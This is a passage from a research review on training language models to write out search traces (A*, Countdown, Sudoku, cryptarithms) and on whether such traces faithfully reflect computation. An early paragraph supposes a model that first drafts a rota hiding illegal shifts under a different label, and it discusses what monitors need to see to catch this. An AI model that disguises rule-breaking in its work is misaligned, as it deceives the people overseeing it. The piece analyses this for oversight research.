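A hospital that wants to know whether a rota exists is better off with a short certificate than with a complete history. The history matters when the supervisor wants to know whether the method is sound.

Gocht and colleagues found a bug in their own solver's code for linear inequalities, which rounded incorrectly when a variable and its coefficient were both negative. The bug never led to a wrong answer in their conventional tests. Once they added proof logging for that code, the checker identified the faulty line, even though the solver was still returning correct solutions. A checker that works backwards could miss such a bug because it skips lines that the conclusion doesn't depend on, including invalid steps in irrelevant branches.

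A reasoning model's abandoned branches can also reveal the kinds of solution it will consider. Suppose a model first drafts a rota that hides illegal shifts under a different label, then happens to find a legal one and submits that. The final rota passes every check. Only the history contains the first attempt, so automated monitors of the kind Korbak and colleagues recommend would need access to it. Trimming the history to what is needed to prove the final rota correct would remove that attempt, since the legal rota doesn't depend on it.

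A lost record is also harder to recover for a model than for a solver. Rerunning a deterministic solver repeats the same search and regenerates its log. A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so a second run may take a different route, and the first trace may be the only record of what the first run tried.

A supervisor can choose something between 104 gigabytes and 88 numbers. A trace that keeps the search tree but drops the propagation can be a small fraction of the full size, as with the Golomb ruler. A written search could similarly keep each guess and the reason for abandoning it, with a separate certificate to establish the answer.

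## Teaching a model to write out its search

A model is more likely to write down its guesses and dead ends if its training texts contain them. Most published text gives only a finished solution, so in early 2024 two research groups made their own training texts. They ran ordinary search programs on puzzles, wrote out the runs as sequences of tokens, and trained transformers from scratch to continue such sequences.

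### The first models trained on dead ends

In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained a model on written records of A\*, a best-first search that finds shortest routes. A\* keeps a list of positions it has discovered but not yet explored, and always explores the one with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to go. The training text has a "create" line for each discovered position and a "close" line for each explored one, with its coordinates and both distances. Because every line names its position, a reader can follow the search even when it jumps between branches. In the paper's 3×3 example, position (1, 1) has a "create" line but no "close" line, so this branch was still open when the search reached the goal.

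Lehnert and colleagues designed the text so that the preceding tokens always determine the next one. Their models reproduced A*'s whole run, thousands of tokens long, without error for more than 90% of new mazes. They also tried Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks and one wrong push can make the rest impossible. A model with 45 million parameters found an optimal plan for 90.8% of test puzzles when trained on A*'s runs, and for 86.8% when trained on plans alone.

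Lehnert and colleagues then had the model write 32 searches for each training puzzle, kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, and trained the model on these. After three rounds, it found optimal plans for 93.7% of test puzzles, with searches 26.8% shorter than A*'s on average. They called this model Searchformer and concluded that it had discovered a more efficient way to plan. But their filter checked only the final plan and the length, not the steps in between. The "create" and "close" lines therefore no longer record a run of a known algorithm, and a reader can't rely on A*'s rules to interpret them.

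*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, one can compute 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18. Gandhi and colleagues wrote out 500,000 runs of 12 simple search strategies. Only 57% of the runs reached the target. A model trained on these runs solved 51.27% of new problems, while one trained only on optimal solutions solved 25.73%.

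The training texts record each state the search visits and label each return, as in "Moving to Node #0,1". They leave out the options the program discarded and the scores it used to rank its options. Four numbers allow up to 24 first operations (six pairs, four operations each). One sample text lists five of these and omits the rest, so a reader can tell where the search went but not why it ignored the other options. The trained model's own texts also contained about two arithmetic errors each.

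Training the model further, either on its own successful attempts or by reinforcement learning, raised its accuracy by five or six percentage points. The improved models solved about 36% of a set of training problems that the original programs had failed to solve, and about 4% of a harder set that none of the 12 strategies could solve. Gandhi and colleagues concluded that language models can learn to search in text and may discover new strategies. They used only problems with four numbers because a written search with five can take 60,000 tokens.

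Later projects edited the training texts to teach recovery from errors. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) starts from a model's own failed searches. The method finds where a search went wrong after reaching a correct intermediate state and changes one line so that the text reaches the next correct state. It then deletes what follows and lets the model continue. *LogicTrack* (2026) uses texts that contain a wrong step, a backtrack marker, and then a step that a logic solver has verified. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) trains a model to name the node it is returning to and to give the reason for the failure. A program that checks the rules supplies that reason.

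A reader of such a return knows where it goes back to and why the branch failed. But in all three projects, a known solution or a checking program outside the model determined where the text should turn back, and the model learned to write those decisions as if it had made them.

### One long search or many short attempts

Gandhi and colleagues' comparison was uneven, because the model trained on searches could try many routes within 4,096 tokens, while the model trained on solutions got a single attempt. Qin and colleagues compared the two kinds of training at equal compute. They trained a backtracking model on written depth-first searches and a direct model on the same texts with the failed branches removed. At test time, the backtracking model wrote one long search, while the direct model made many independent attempts and was credited with solving a problem if any attempt was correct.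 This is a fair measure for puzzles whose answers are easy to check.

The compute needed to generate a text grows faster than its length because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. By Qin and colleagues' formula, a 4,096-token search by their Countdown model takes about as much compute as eleven 512-token attempts, although it is only eight times as long as one attempt.

The two games had opposite outcomes:

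| | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the search tree | 3 | 50 to 60 |
| Problems solved by the program that wrote the training searches | 57% | 98% |
| Better at equal cost | many direct attempts | one written search |
| Effect of a larger backtracking model | none | higher accuracy |

In Countdown, the backtracking model solved 102 of 200 test problems with the full 4,096 tokens. Qin and colleagues think the model was constrained by the search program it had learned from. It tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the program, and even a model eight times as large did no better, since the program solved only 57%. The direct model, which had never seen the program's failed branches, needed no more than ten attempts for most of the problems it could solve.

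They also argue that the training made the model write down steps it could have worked out silently. When they cut one step from every written search, the number of solved problems rose from 102 to 124. They describe the 124 as a superset of the original 102, but by their own counts the new model missed 19 of those 102. Even so, the model that wrote out less of its search solved more problems, so a developer who selects models by accuracy may end up with a less complete record of the search.

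Qin and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to the depth of the search tree. When they joined two Countdown problems into a deeper one, the direct model's lead shrank or disappeared. When they made the Sudoku trees shallower by filling in ten more cells of each puzzle, the backtracking model's lead shrank, although the result was unclear for a smaller model.

The Sudoku texts are unusually complete records of choice points, showing where each backtrack returns to and which alternatives were still open. In one example, the search guesses 6 for a cell and lists both remaining candidates, 6 and 8. When another cell runs out of candidates, a "REVERT" line names the guessed cell, and the next line tries 8. That also fails, so the search returns to an earlier cell with candidates 3 and 9. It had already tried 3 there, so it guesses 9, which leads to the solution.

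Qin and colleagues then trained the Countdown models further by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. The backtracking model's accuracy rose to nearly 70%, above the 57% of the program it had learned from, and its mistakes became less like the program's. The direct model's first-attempt accuracy rose to about 42%, but its attempts became so similar that making more of them helped much less.

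As with Searchformer, a reader can then no longer rely on the original program's rules to fill in what the text omits.

### A search that fine-tuning did not teach

Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, describes a case where training on written search failed almost completely. The problems come from a public competition with nine kinds of puzzle, and the same programs generate the public examples and the hidden test. Patel reconstructed a solver for each kind, used the solvers to write out the steps for newly generated problems, and fine-tuned Nemotron-3-Nano, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, on the results. The fine-tuning trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights. Each answer had to fit into 7,680 tokens.

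| Task | Solver | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals | 100% | about 100% |
| Unit conversion | 100% | about 100% |
| Distance fallen under gravity | 100% | about 100% |
| Letter-substitution cipher | 100% | about 99% |
| Rule that transforms eight bits | 98.9% | 67.8% |
| Equations in digits, known operator | 95.1% | 83% |
| Equations in digits, new operator | 20.6% | 18% |
| Cryptarithm, known operator | 71% | 1–7% |
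| Cryptarithm, new operator | 59% | 2% |

In a cryptarithm, symbols replace the digits of a few equations. The solver must find which digit each symbol stands for, which operation each operator sign stands for, and whether the numbers are written backwards. The generator picks the symbols at random for every problem, so their appearance gives no clue. Patel's solver guesses digits, checks them against all the equations together, and backtracks.

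Patel tried eleven designs for the written search, then reinforcement learning and training on the model's own correct answers. Accuracy on the 71% task never exceeded 7%. Three other models, with 3 to 21 billion parameters, scored 1% to 4% after training on the same texts.

Patel checked 7,566 lines from 100 of the model's texts to find out what went wrong. In elimination lines, which decide whether to drop a candidate, the arithmetic was correct 97–100% of the time, but the verdict followed from the line's own numbers only 16–57% of the time (the detailed results give 51% as the upper end). In one case, the model needed a product ending in 4. It listed several products, including "6*4 ends 4", but concluded "none matches -> drop" and so eliminated the correct operation.

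According to Patel, the model had learned the verdict as a stock phrase. The phrase is always true where it appears in the training texts, so a model can learn to write it without learning the check behind it. But the texts also include lines in which a candidate matches and survives, so they contain the information needed to learn the check. The model still did not learn it, even when Patel had the lines restate the evidence for their verdicts.

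With texts that narrated the backtracking step by step, the model hit the token limit on 64–72% of problems. In one design, 69% of its answers repeated the same attempt. In the other 31%, the model broke off and guessed, and one of those 31 guesses was correct. Patel attributes this to the model having no list of what it had already tried. One design included a running count of attempts, but a count doesn't show which assignments have failed. Phua and colleagues' small transformer likewise needed a list of the child nodes it had already visited.

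The eight-bit task shows how much the source of the training text can matter. Training on Patel's hand-written solutions produced accuracies of about 5%. The solutions stated the rule without showing how to find it, because Patel already knew the answer. When Patel instead trained the model on its own correct attempts, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 67.8%, and the share of answers cut off by the token limit fell from 18.6% to 0.2%. Texts edited by someone who knows the solution, as in the follow-ups to Stream of Search, may also leave out how to find it.

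In a final test, Patel revealed part or all of the symbol-to-digit key in the prompt and fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy was 3% without the key, 4.8% with half of it (2 of 42 problems), and 57.1% with all of it (24 of 42).

### A log exists, but not a derivation

Patel's solver is a program that works step by step, so a tracer could log every guess, removal, dead end and return in text. With the right attributes, that log would be a faithful trace in Deransart's sense. So Patel is wrong, if taken literally, to conclude that "no faithful forward chain-of-thought exists to imitate" when a problem can be solved only by such a search.

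Almost all of these puzzles require guessing, so they have no left-to-right derivation in which each digit follows from what is already written. Patel tested for this by running propagation without guesses, which solved 1 of 659 problems and nearly always stalled with at most two of about ten digits fixed. The 4-queens puzzle also requires guessing, but its whole search fits into a short table.

A guess can also follow from the text in a weaker sense. If a 4-queens solver always tries rows in increasing order, a reader of the text knows that the first guess must be Q1=1, even though Q1=1 is false. Every token in Lehnert and colleagues' A* texts follows from the earlier text in this way, as does every token in the texts of the hand-built SAT transformer. The same could be true of a cryptarithm search if it guessed in a fixed order and wrote down everything the order depends on.

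Length is a more serious obstacle. Patel's solver collects up to 3,000 assignments that fit, weights each by how plausible its operations are, and returns the answer with the most support. Just listing 3,000 assignments of ten digits takes 30,000 tokens, about four times the 7,680-token limit. For such problems a complete log exists, but the model had no room to write it, so the solver's 71% isn't a realistic target.

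The experiment with the key supports the claim that the search is the part that fails, but it can't show that every written search would fail, because the full key removes nearly all of the search. With half the key, the model still solved almost none of the problems. If that half reveals five of the ten digits, at most 120 assignments of the other five remain for each reading of the operators, compared with 3.6 million for all ten, so the size of the search can't be the only obstacle. However, the model did well on the equations with visible digits, where the solver tries a fixed list of operations until one fits, so it could handle a short series of trials.

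The amount of training may matter more. Each cryptarithm run used between about 700 and 3,700 texts. In the first run, the model trained on 1,138 texts for three passes. Its average prediction error per token fell from 0.146 after the first pass to about 0.001 by the end of training. Patel takes this as a sign that training error is a poor guide to learning. Memorizing the texts on the second and third passes would also produce this drop.

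The results also cover only a narrow range of conditions. The adapter amounted to about 2.7% of the model's weights, and Patel ran each configuration once. Patel also tested two larger models on 20 problems each, without fine-tuning and under the same token limit. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, solved one, and Nemotron-Super, with 120 billion, ran out of tokens on all 20. With so few problems, the true success rates could be as high as about 24% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 16% for Nemotron-Super. The limit of 7,680 tokens is only 6% of the 128,000 that some frontier models can write in one response. The results therefore don't show whether a current frontier model with a higher token limit could write out such a search correctly.

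The winning team in the competition got around the obstacle by moving most of the search out of the text. They computed in advance which operations and digits fit each pattern of repeated symbols in an equation, and trained their model to memorize the resulting catalogue of 4,205 patterns. For each problem, the model recalls the candidates for the equation with the fewest, then checks them against the other equations. According to Patel, this checking is a short depth-first search in the text. The model therefore did learn to write a search once the catalogue had made it small, although Patel describes the method as memorization and verification instead of search.

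### Sudoku with rules and marked guesses

*Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos, 2025), published nine months before Patel's study, describes a much smaller model that learned to write out long Sudoku searches, with guesses and backtracking, almost perfectly. The model is a transformer with 42 million parameters, and it writes each move as a single token. For example, 359 puts a 9 in row 3, column 5.

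The training texts alternate between deduction and guessing:

1. The text fills in every cell that four simple rules determine. One rule fills a cell that has only one possible digit, and the other three fill the only possible place for a digit in a row, a column or a box.
2. When the rules yield nothing more, a marker says so. A number then gives the current depth of guessing, and the next token is the guess.
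3. The rules apply again, and if cells are still empty, the text makes another guess one level deeper.
4. If a cell has no possible digit left, the text writes a dead-end marker and tries a different digit in the cell it guessed last.

The text doesn't reprint the board after backtracking, so both the reader and the model have to work out which placements came after the abandoned guess and ignore them.

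Giannoulis and colleagues also changed how training scores the model. When several cells are ready to fill, ordinary training would reward only the move that happens to come next in the text. Their version rewards every valid move in the set S, by minimizing

−Σ log pᵢ, where the sum runs over all i in S

and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to move i. The model therefore doesn't have to learn an arbitrary order of propagation, and it learned the rules much faster.

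The model solved 98.9% of 100,000 random puzzles. An earlier transformer of the same design solved about 67% after training on texts that used the simple rules and five more advanced deduction strategies, but no guesses. Giannoulis and colleagues also trained a model on a variant of SAT in which exactly one entry in each clause must be true. That model solved 99.1% of problems with 25 variables and 15 clauses.

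Model size doesn't explain the contrast with Patel's results, since Patel's adapter alone had about 880 million trainable parameters, some 20 times as many as this entire network. The amount of training differed far more. Giannoulis and colleagues trained for three million steps on 32 puzzles at a time, or 96 million puzzles in total. The model saw each puzzle only once, so it could not succeed by memorizing texts.

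Propagation also fills in much more of a Sudoku than of a cryptarithm. In a Sudoku, a correct guess often forces many other cells, and each forced digit follows from a few placements already in the text. Giannoulis and colleagues found that the four rules and at most one well-chosen guess solve 99.8% of random Sudokus. The Sudoku result therefore shows that a transformer can learn to write out guesses and backtracking when deduction keeps the search small, but it is weaker evidence about problems that need long chains of guesses.

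A second version of the system doesn't backtrack. It makes a single guess, applies the rules, and starts again from the beginning if the guess doesn't lead to a solution, with no memory of what it has tried. If the useful guesses have a combined probability P, it needs 1/P attempts on average. Giannoulis and colleagues trained the model to minimize this number. It solved 99.8% of puzzles, and half of them took no more than about 1.5 guesses. The researchers think this version beat the backtracking one because its training texts contained only successful guesses, whereas a model trained on texts with dead ends also learns to write the wrong guesses that lead to them. Qin and colleagues raised the same objection to training on written search.

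The more accurate system leaves a less complete record of its search. Anyone who keeps only the last attempt sees one guess that worked and can't tell how many failed before it. That guess is also better informed than it looks. Before choosing it, the model processes 81 additional positions, one for each cell, which it has learned to use for predicting the whole solution. The system then removes these positions, so the prediction that guided the guess never appears in the finished text.

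## Correct answers after invalid search records

A model that has learned to write out searches may give the right answer even when the written search contains errors. Measuring how often this happens requires checking every line, which is slow and often inconclusive for a trace in ordinary English. Traces of A\*, the route-finding algorithm that Searchformer learned from, are much easier to check because a program can test each line against the algorithm's rules.

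### Checking an A\* trace

The traces use the same "create" and "close" lines as Searchformer's. Positions created but not yet closed form the open list. A\* closes the open position with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the distance travelled and h is the estimated distance to the goal. Here h is the number of horizontal and vertical steps, ignoring walls.

Suppose a 3×3 maze has its start at (0, 0), its goal at (2, 0) and a wall between them at (1, 0). After A\* closes (0, 0) and (0, 1), the open positions are (1, 1), with f = 2 + 2 = 4, and (0, 2), with f = 2 + 4 = 6. A\* therefore closes (1, 1). The table shows some lines that a model might write next. Each line gives an action, the two coordinates, g and h.

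| Next line | Verdict |
|---|---|
| create 2 1 c3 c1 | valid: (2, 1) is free and next to (1, 1) |
| create 1 0 c3 c1 | invalid: (1, 0) is a wall |
| create 2 2 c4 c2 | invalid: (2, 2) is not next to (1, 1) |
| close 2 1 c3 c1 | invalid: (2, 1) is not on the open list yet |
| close 0 1 c1 c3 | invalid: (0, 1) is already closed |

In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) built a checker that reads a trace in order and keeps its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace if any step is illegal or if the search never closes the goal. In the first version of the paper, closing (0, 2) before (1, 1) would also be an error, because (1, 1) has the lower f. The later version's list of errors omits this, so a search could pass even if it explored positions in an order A\* would never follow. The later version does require the final plan to match the trace.

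The checker compares the text only with the rules of A\*, so a valid trace doesn't show that the network found its route that way.

A valid step can also be a poor choice, because a search can legally abandon a branch that leads to a solution. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of the Countdown number game in which a BACK line restores an earlier state. A modified A\* search generates the training traces. In one trace, the target is 425 and the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. The search computes 6 × 75 = 450, goes back, and then reaches the target with 10 × 50 − 75. It could also have reached the target from 450, since 50 ÷ 10 × 3 + 10 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425.

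### Training on another maze's trace

Stechly and colleagues trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 50,000 mazes, each a 30×30 grid without loops. They trained one model on only the mazes and their solutions, and a second on the correct A\* traces as well. For a third, they shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each maze came with its own solution but another maze's search. They then tested the models on 1,000 new mazes of each of five types, counting a plan as correct if it led from the start to the goal without hitting a wall.

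| Test mazes | No trace: correct plans | Correct traces: correct plans | Share of those plans with a valid trace | Swapped traces: correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (as in training) | 4.0% | 50.1% | 95.2% | 51.6% |
| Kruskal (also without loops) | 2.1% | 49.7% | 96.2% | 51.9% |
| Depth-first (long corridors) | 2.8% | 30.8% | 82.1% | 41.7% |
| Drunkard's walk (caves with loops) | 0.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 26.0% |
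| Searchformer style (random walls) | 0.0% | 0.0% | none correct | 0.2% |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but it did at least as well as the model trained on correct traces on every type of maze, and ten times as well on the caves. The later version of the paper includes models trained on Searchformer-style mazes. On new mazes of that type, the swapped model solved 89.1% and the model trained on correct traces solved 56.2%. In a second training run, they solved 86.8% and 64.9%. A different shuffle of the traces gave 86.4%, so the result doesn't depend on one particular shuffle.

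Stechly and colleagues call the correlation between valid traces and correct plans loose. That fits the caves, where 24 of the 25 correct plans followed an invalid trace. It fits less well for mazes like those in training, where only about one in 20 correct plans followed an invalid trace.

The later version also breaks down the errors of a model trained on correct traces. Of all its responses, 42.6% had no errors and 35.8% contained a line that the checker could not parse. In another 8.2%, the written search was legal but the plan didn't match it.

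### What reinforcement learning changed

The researchers then gave some of the models further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct plans and ignored the traces. The table shows the effect on models that had learned from a mixture of correct and swapped traces, tested on mazes of the training type. (These models come from the later version of the paper, which trained for longer, so their starting accuracy isn't comparable with the first table.)

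| Swapped share of training traces | Correct plans, before and after | Valid traces among correct plans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% |
| half | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% |
| three quarters | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% |

Accuracy rose in all three cases, while trace validity rose in one and fell in two. The model that ended with the highest accuracy had the fewest valid traces. Results were also mixed among models trained only on correct traces: the share of all responses with a valid trace rose from 42.6% to 47.8% for one trained on Wilson mazes and fell from 39.7% to 32.8% for one trained on Searchformer-style mazes.

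Trace validity may still matter within a single model. Before reinforcement learning, 81.2% of the half-swapped model's correct plans followed a valid trace, although only half of its training traces were valid. If the model wrote valid and invalid traces about equally often, a response with a valid trace was more than four times as likely to succeed as one with an invalid trace.

### The argument against reading traces as thoughts

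*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam et al., 2026), by several of the same researchers, all at Arizona State University, draws on these results to argue against treating intermediate tokens as human-like thinking. Its argument starts from the fact that reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer. The text may sound like human thinking simply because the models learned from human writing. A person who says "aha" may have had a sudden insight, but when a model writes "aha", the only change to the model is one more token in its input.

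In mazes, a program can check whether a reasoning trace means what it appears to mean, which nobody can do mechanically for the text large models produce. There, correct plans follow invalid traces, reinforcement learning doesn't reliably fix the traces, and swapped traces work about as well as correct ones. Accuracy dipped when the researchers mixed swapped and correct traces, which suggests to them that traces help by giving the model a consistent pattern rather than through their meaning. They report a similar result for pretrained Llama and Qwen models they fine-tuned to answer questions. Training on incorrect intermediate steps even gave higher accuracy than training on correct ones.

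The researchers also argue that a longer trace is not evidence of more effort. They gave a maze-trained model 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, where A\* would need very little search. The model solved only five and often kept writing until it reached its output limit.

Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that people should check the answer and not judge it by its trace. In a study by members of the group, people who saw a trace or a summary of it became more likely to accept wrong answers. Kambhampati and colleagues also think it unwise to rely on traces for safety monitoring. But their main claim is only that intermediate tokens don't need to have a meaning people can interpret, though they can. They exclude both research on how the tokens help the model itself and messages to outside tools, which those tools must be able to understand.

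As an alternative, they suggest thinking of a trace as an addition A to the task T that makes success more likely:

P(the model solves T given T and A) > P(the model solves T given T alone).

This inequality doesn't settle what the trace means, because both a correct derivation and gibberish could satisfy it. The argument about "aha" also shows only that such a word may be meaningless. A model's text is its only memory between tokens, so one more token can change everything it writes afterwards. In the SAT transformer that Pan and colleagues built by hand, for example, a single backtrack token marks a real change in the search.

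### Swapped traces in arithmetic

The main qualification comes from a paper that shares three of its six authors with the position paper. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the swap with arithmetic word problems from iGSM, a program that generates problems along with the exact quantities needed to solve them.

In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (sections of the gut), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 + 18 = 16 organs, for a total of 21 × 16 = 14 organs. The problem also mentions walruses, which are irrelevant. This solution takes five operations.

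The checker tests whether the trace defines each name before using it, whether each step uses exactly the quantities it should, and whether the arithmetic is right. The trace must also end with the quantity in the question. Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, and tested them on problems with up to 23. In some training sets, they scrambled the words and numbers in the first part of each trace.

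| Training traces | 1 to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| first 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| first 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| none | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Always answering 0 would score about 15%, so the swapped model showed almost no ability to solve the longest problems. Its average of 81.7% comes mostly from short ones. It solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, 57% of those with nine, and 20% of those with fifteen. Its accuracy fell sharply well within the training range, where the model with correct traces still solved almost everything.

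The scrambling results show that a trace can be useful without being valid. The model with 30% scrambling never wrote a trace that passed the checker, but it solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model without traces. The scrambled opening of its traces still contained the right kinds of names and numbers, and the sentences after the opening were intact.

Even for the model trained on correct traces, the share of correct answers that followed an invalid trace rose with problem length, from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Just over half of the 750 such traces at 23 operations had errors that could be found only by comparing the trace with the problem.

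Many of these answers were right by coincidence. In 234 of the 750 traces, a step used the wrong quantity but still got the right value. For example, in the manatee problem, adding the number of manatees rather than the number of salivary glands to the 18 ilea would be invalid, but the result would be the same because both numbers are 21. In another 119 traces, a later multiplication by zero eliminated the error. Hidden reasoning isn't needed to explain the correct answers in these cases.

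Validity also remained a strong sign of a correct answer. At 23 operations, the model was right after 1,626 of its 1,735 valid traces (94%) and 750 of its 2,361 invalid ones (32%). However, a correct answer alone doesn't show that the trace is valid.

Puduppully and colleagues also tested an earlier claim that models plan ahead. Ye and colleagues, who created iGSM, based this claim on their models computing only the quantities a question needed, but the training traces never included unnecessary steps. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a new model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces on 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. When they changed the question but kept the rest of the problem the same, the original model sometimes computed quantities that only the old question had needed.

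### Why the two results differ

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes changed the layout of a fixed-size grid, while the harder arithmetic problems needed more sequential steps. A long calculation has to be carried out in the text, and a swapped trace leaves no place for the intermediate results. The form of the answer may matter too. A maze plan is a long sequence of moves, so it gives the model more text to work with than an arithmetic answer, which is a single number.

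*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) describes a dispute over whether intermediate text helps because of the facts and intermediate values it contains or because additional tokens allow extra computation. *Beyond Semantics* and its sequel bear on this dispute because a swapped trace provides extra tokens without the relevant content. In the small maze models, swapped traces gave a large gain over no trace, but in arithmetic they gave none, so extra tokens can't be the whole explanation.

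The gain also disappeared in a larger pretrained model. In preliminary tests, Stechly and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on the same kinds of maze data, with the A\* steps written as English sentences:

| Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (as in training) | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Kruskal | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
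| Depth-first | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Drunkard's walk | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Searchformer style | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

They emphasize that training on swapped traces greatly improved on the original model, which solved 1.3% of the Wilson mazes. But training on solutions alone did slightly better still for the first three types and much better for the caves. Correct traces gave a clear advantage on the depth-first mazes, where every correct plan followed a valid trace. On the caves, correct traces did worse than no traces, and only 33.7% of the correct plans followed a valid one. (Stechly and colleagues note that Qwen may already have learned to solve mazes before they fine-tuned it.)

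A reasoning model differs from all of these in ways that could change the result in either direction. It is first trained on human text, in which words usually have their ordinary meaning, and then gets far more reinforcement learning on far more varied problems. Puduppully and colleagues accept that their small models don't justify direct conclusions about frontier systems, and they call for testing those systems on unfamiliar problems.

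In such tests, counting invalid lines would not be enough, because some lines matter more than others. A model may keep checking an answer it has already settled on. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that three open-weight reasoning models proposed an answer eight times per trace on average, but about 87% of the time it was the same answer throughout. An error in one of the later checks might change nothing, whereas a false verdict like those in Patel's cryptarithms can permanently eliminate the right answer.

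## What reasoning models do when they write "Wait"

A reasoning model may write "Wait" when it backtracks by undoing a guess and trying another value, when it rechecks a result, or when it repairs a propagation step. Only the first is backtracking in the solver's sense. For example, suppose a model working on 4-queens guesses Q1=1 and Q2=3, then notices that it overlooked a diagonal and corrects its list of free rows. This is a repair rather than backtracking, because both guesses stand.

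Researchers can rarely make these distinctions for every line of a long trace in ordinary English, so they count things that are easier to find, such as the word "Wait", changes in the proposed answer, or changes in the answer they can decode from the model's activations. These are different events, so studies of "Wait" can seem to contradict each other when they don't.

### Where the word comes from

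When DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning, "wait" and similar words became several times more frequent. This led to reports of an "aha moment" in which the model learned to re-evaluate its work. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning produces the word. It examined 18 models trained this way directly from base models (models with pretraining only) that almost never wrote "wait". Median accuracy gains on a set of 500 maths problems were 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 models still almost never used the word. One of those 17 went from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Other openers, such as "hmm" and "hold on", didn't take its place.

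Models usually learn to write "wait" from training data. In the open model OLMo-3, the word rose from about 0.04 to 4 occurrences per 1,000 tokens during a late stage of pretraining that included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning can then raise or lower the rate. One OLMo-3 run raised it from 4.9 to 12.4. But when Kou and colleagues taught the word to a small model and then trained it by reinforcement learning, the model stopped writing it, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The frequency of "wait" is therefore a poor measure of how much a model searches or how well it reasons.

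When "wait" does occur, it can still carry information. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 pairs of partial solutions, one correct and one with an added arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. At the end of the reinforcement learning run, it followed 73.7% of the solutions with an error and 25.4% of those without. For the base model, the figures were 47.1% and 19.9%. The final model therefore wrote "wait" more often after errors, but also more often when there was no error. If one step in ten contained an error, only about a quarter of the final model's uses of "wait" would follow one, since 0.1 × 0.737 / (0.1 × 0.737 + 0.9 × 0.254) ≈ 0.24. Correcting an arithmetic error is also a repair, which needn't involve undoing a guess.

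Asking another language model to judge each sentence has its own risks. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from the beginning and end of the same training run. The experts' labels showed the share of real revisions rising from 1.3% to 15.9%. One model judge's labels showed it falling from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second judge roughly agreed with the experts. Several of the studies below rely on model judges.

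### The same answer, proposed again

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, split traces at each answer proposal, a sentence where the model reaches an answer and could plausibly stop. They used three 32-billion-parameter models: Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a version of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from five benchmarks in maths, science and general knowledge.

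| Model | Traces with one distinct answer | Average proposals in those traces | Backtracking word after a mid-trace proposal | Backtracking word after the last proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 84.4% | 8.6 | 60.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen 3 | 89.3% | 6.0 | 52.2% | 0.9% |
| R1-distilled Qwen | 87.6% | 4.7 | 61.8% | 1.9% |

The backtracking words are "Wait", "But", "However", "Hmm", "Alternatively", "Maybe" and "Another". The contrast between the last two columns is partly a result of how they are defined, because a proposal is the last one only if the model doesn't make another after it. Still, the table shows that these words often follow a proposed answer and that the model usually comes back to the same answer, so "Wait" at this point in a trace mostly introduces rechecking.

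Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, found the same pattern in eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on five maths benchmarks. Over 90% of the passages between one candidate answer and the next left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

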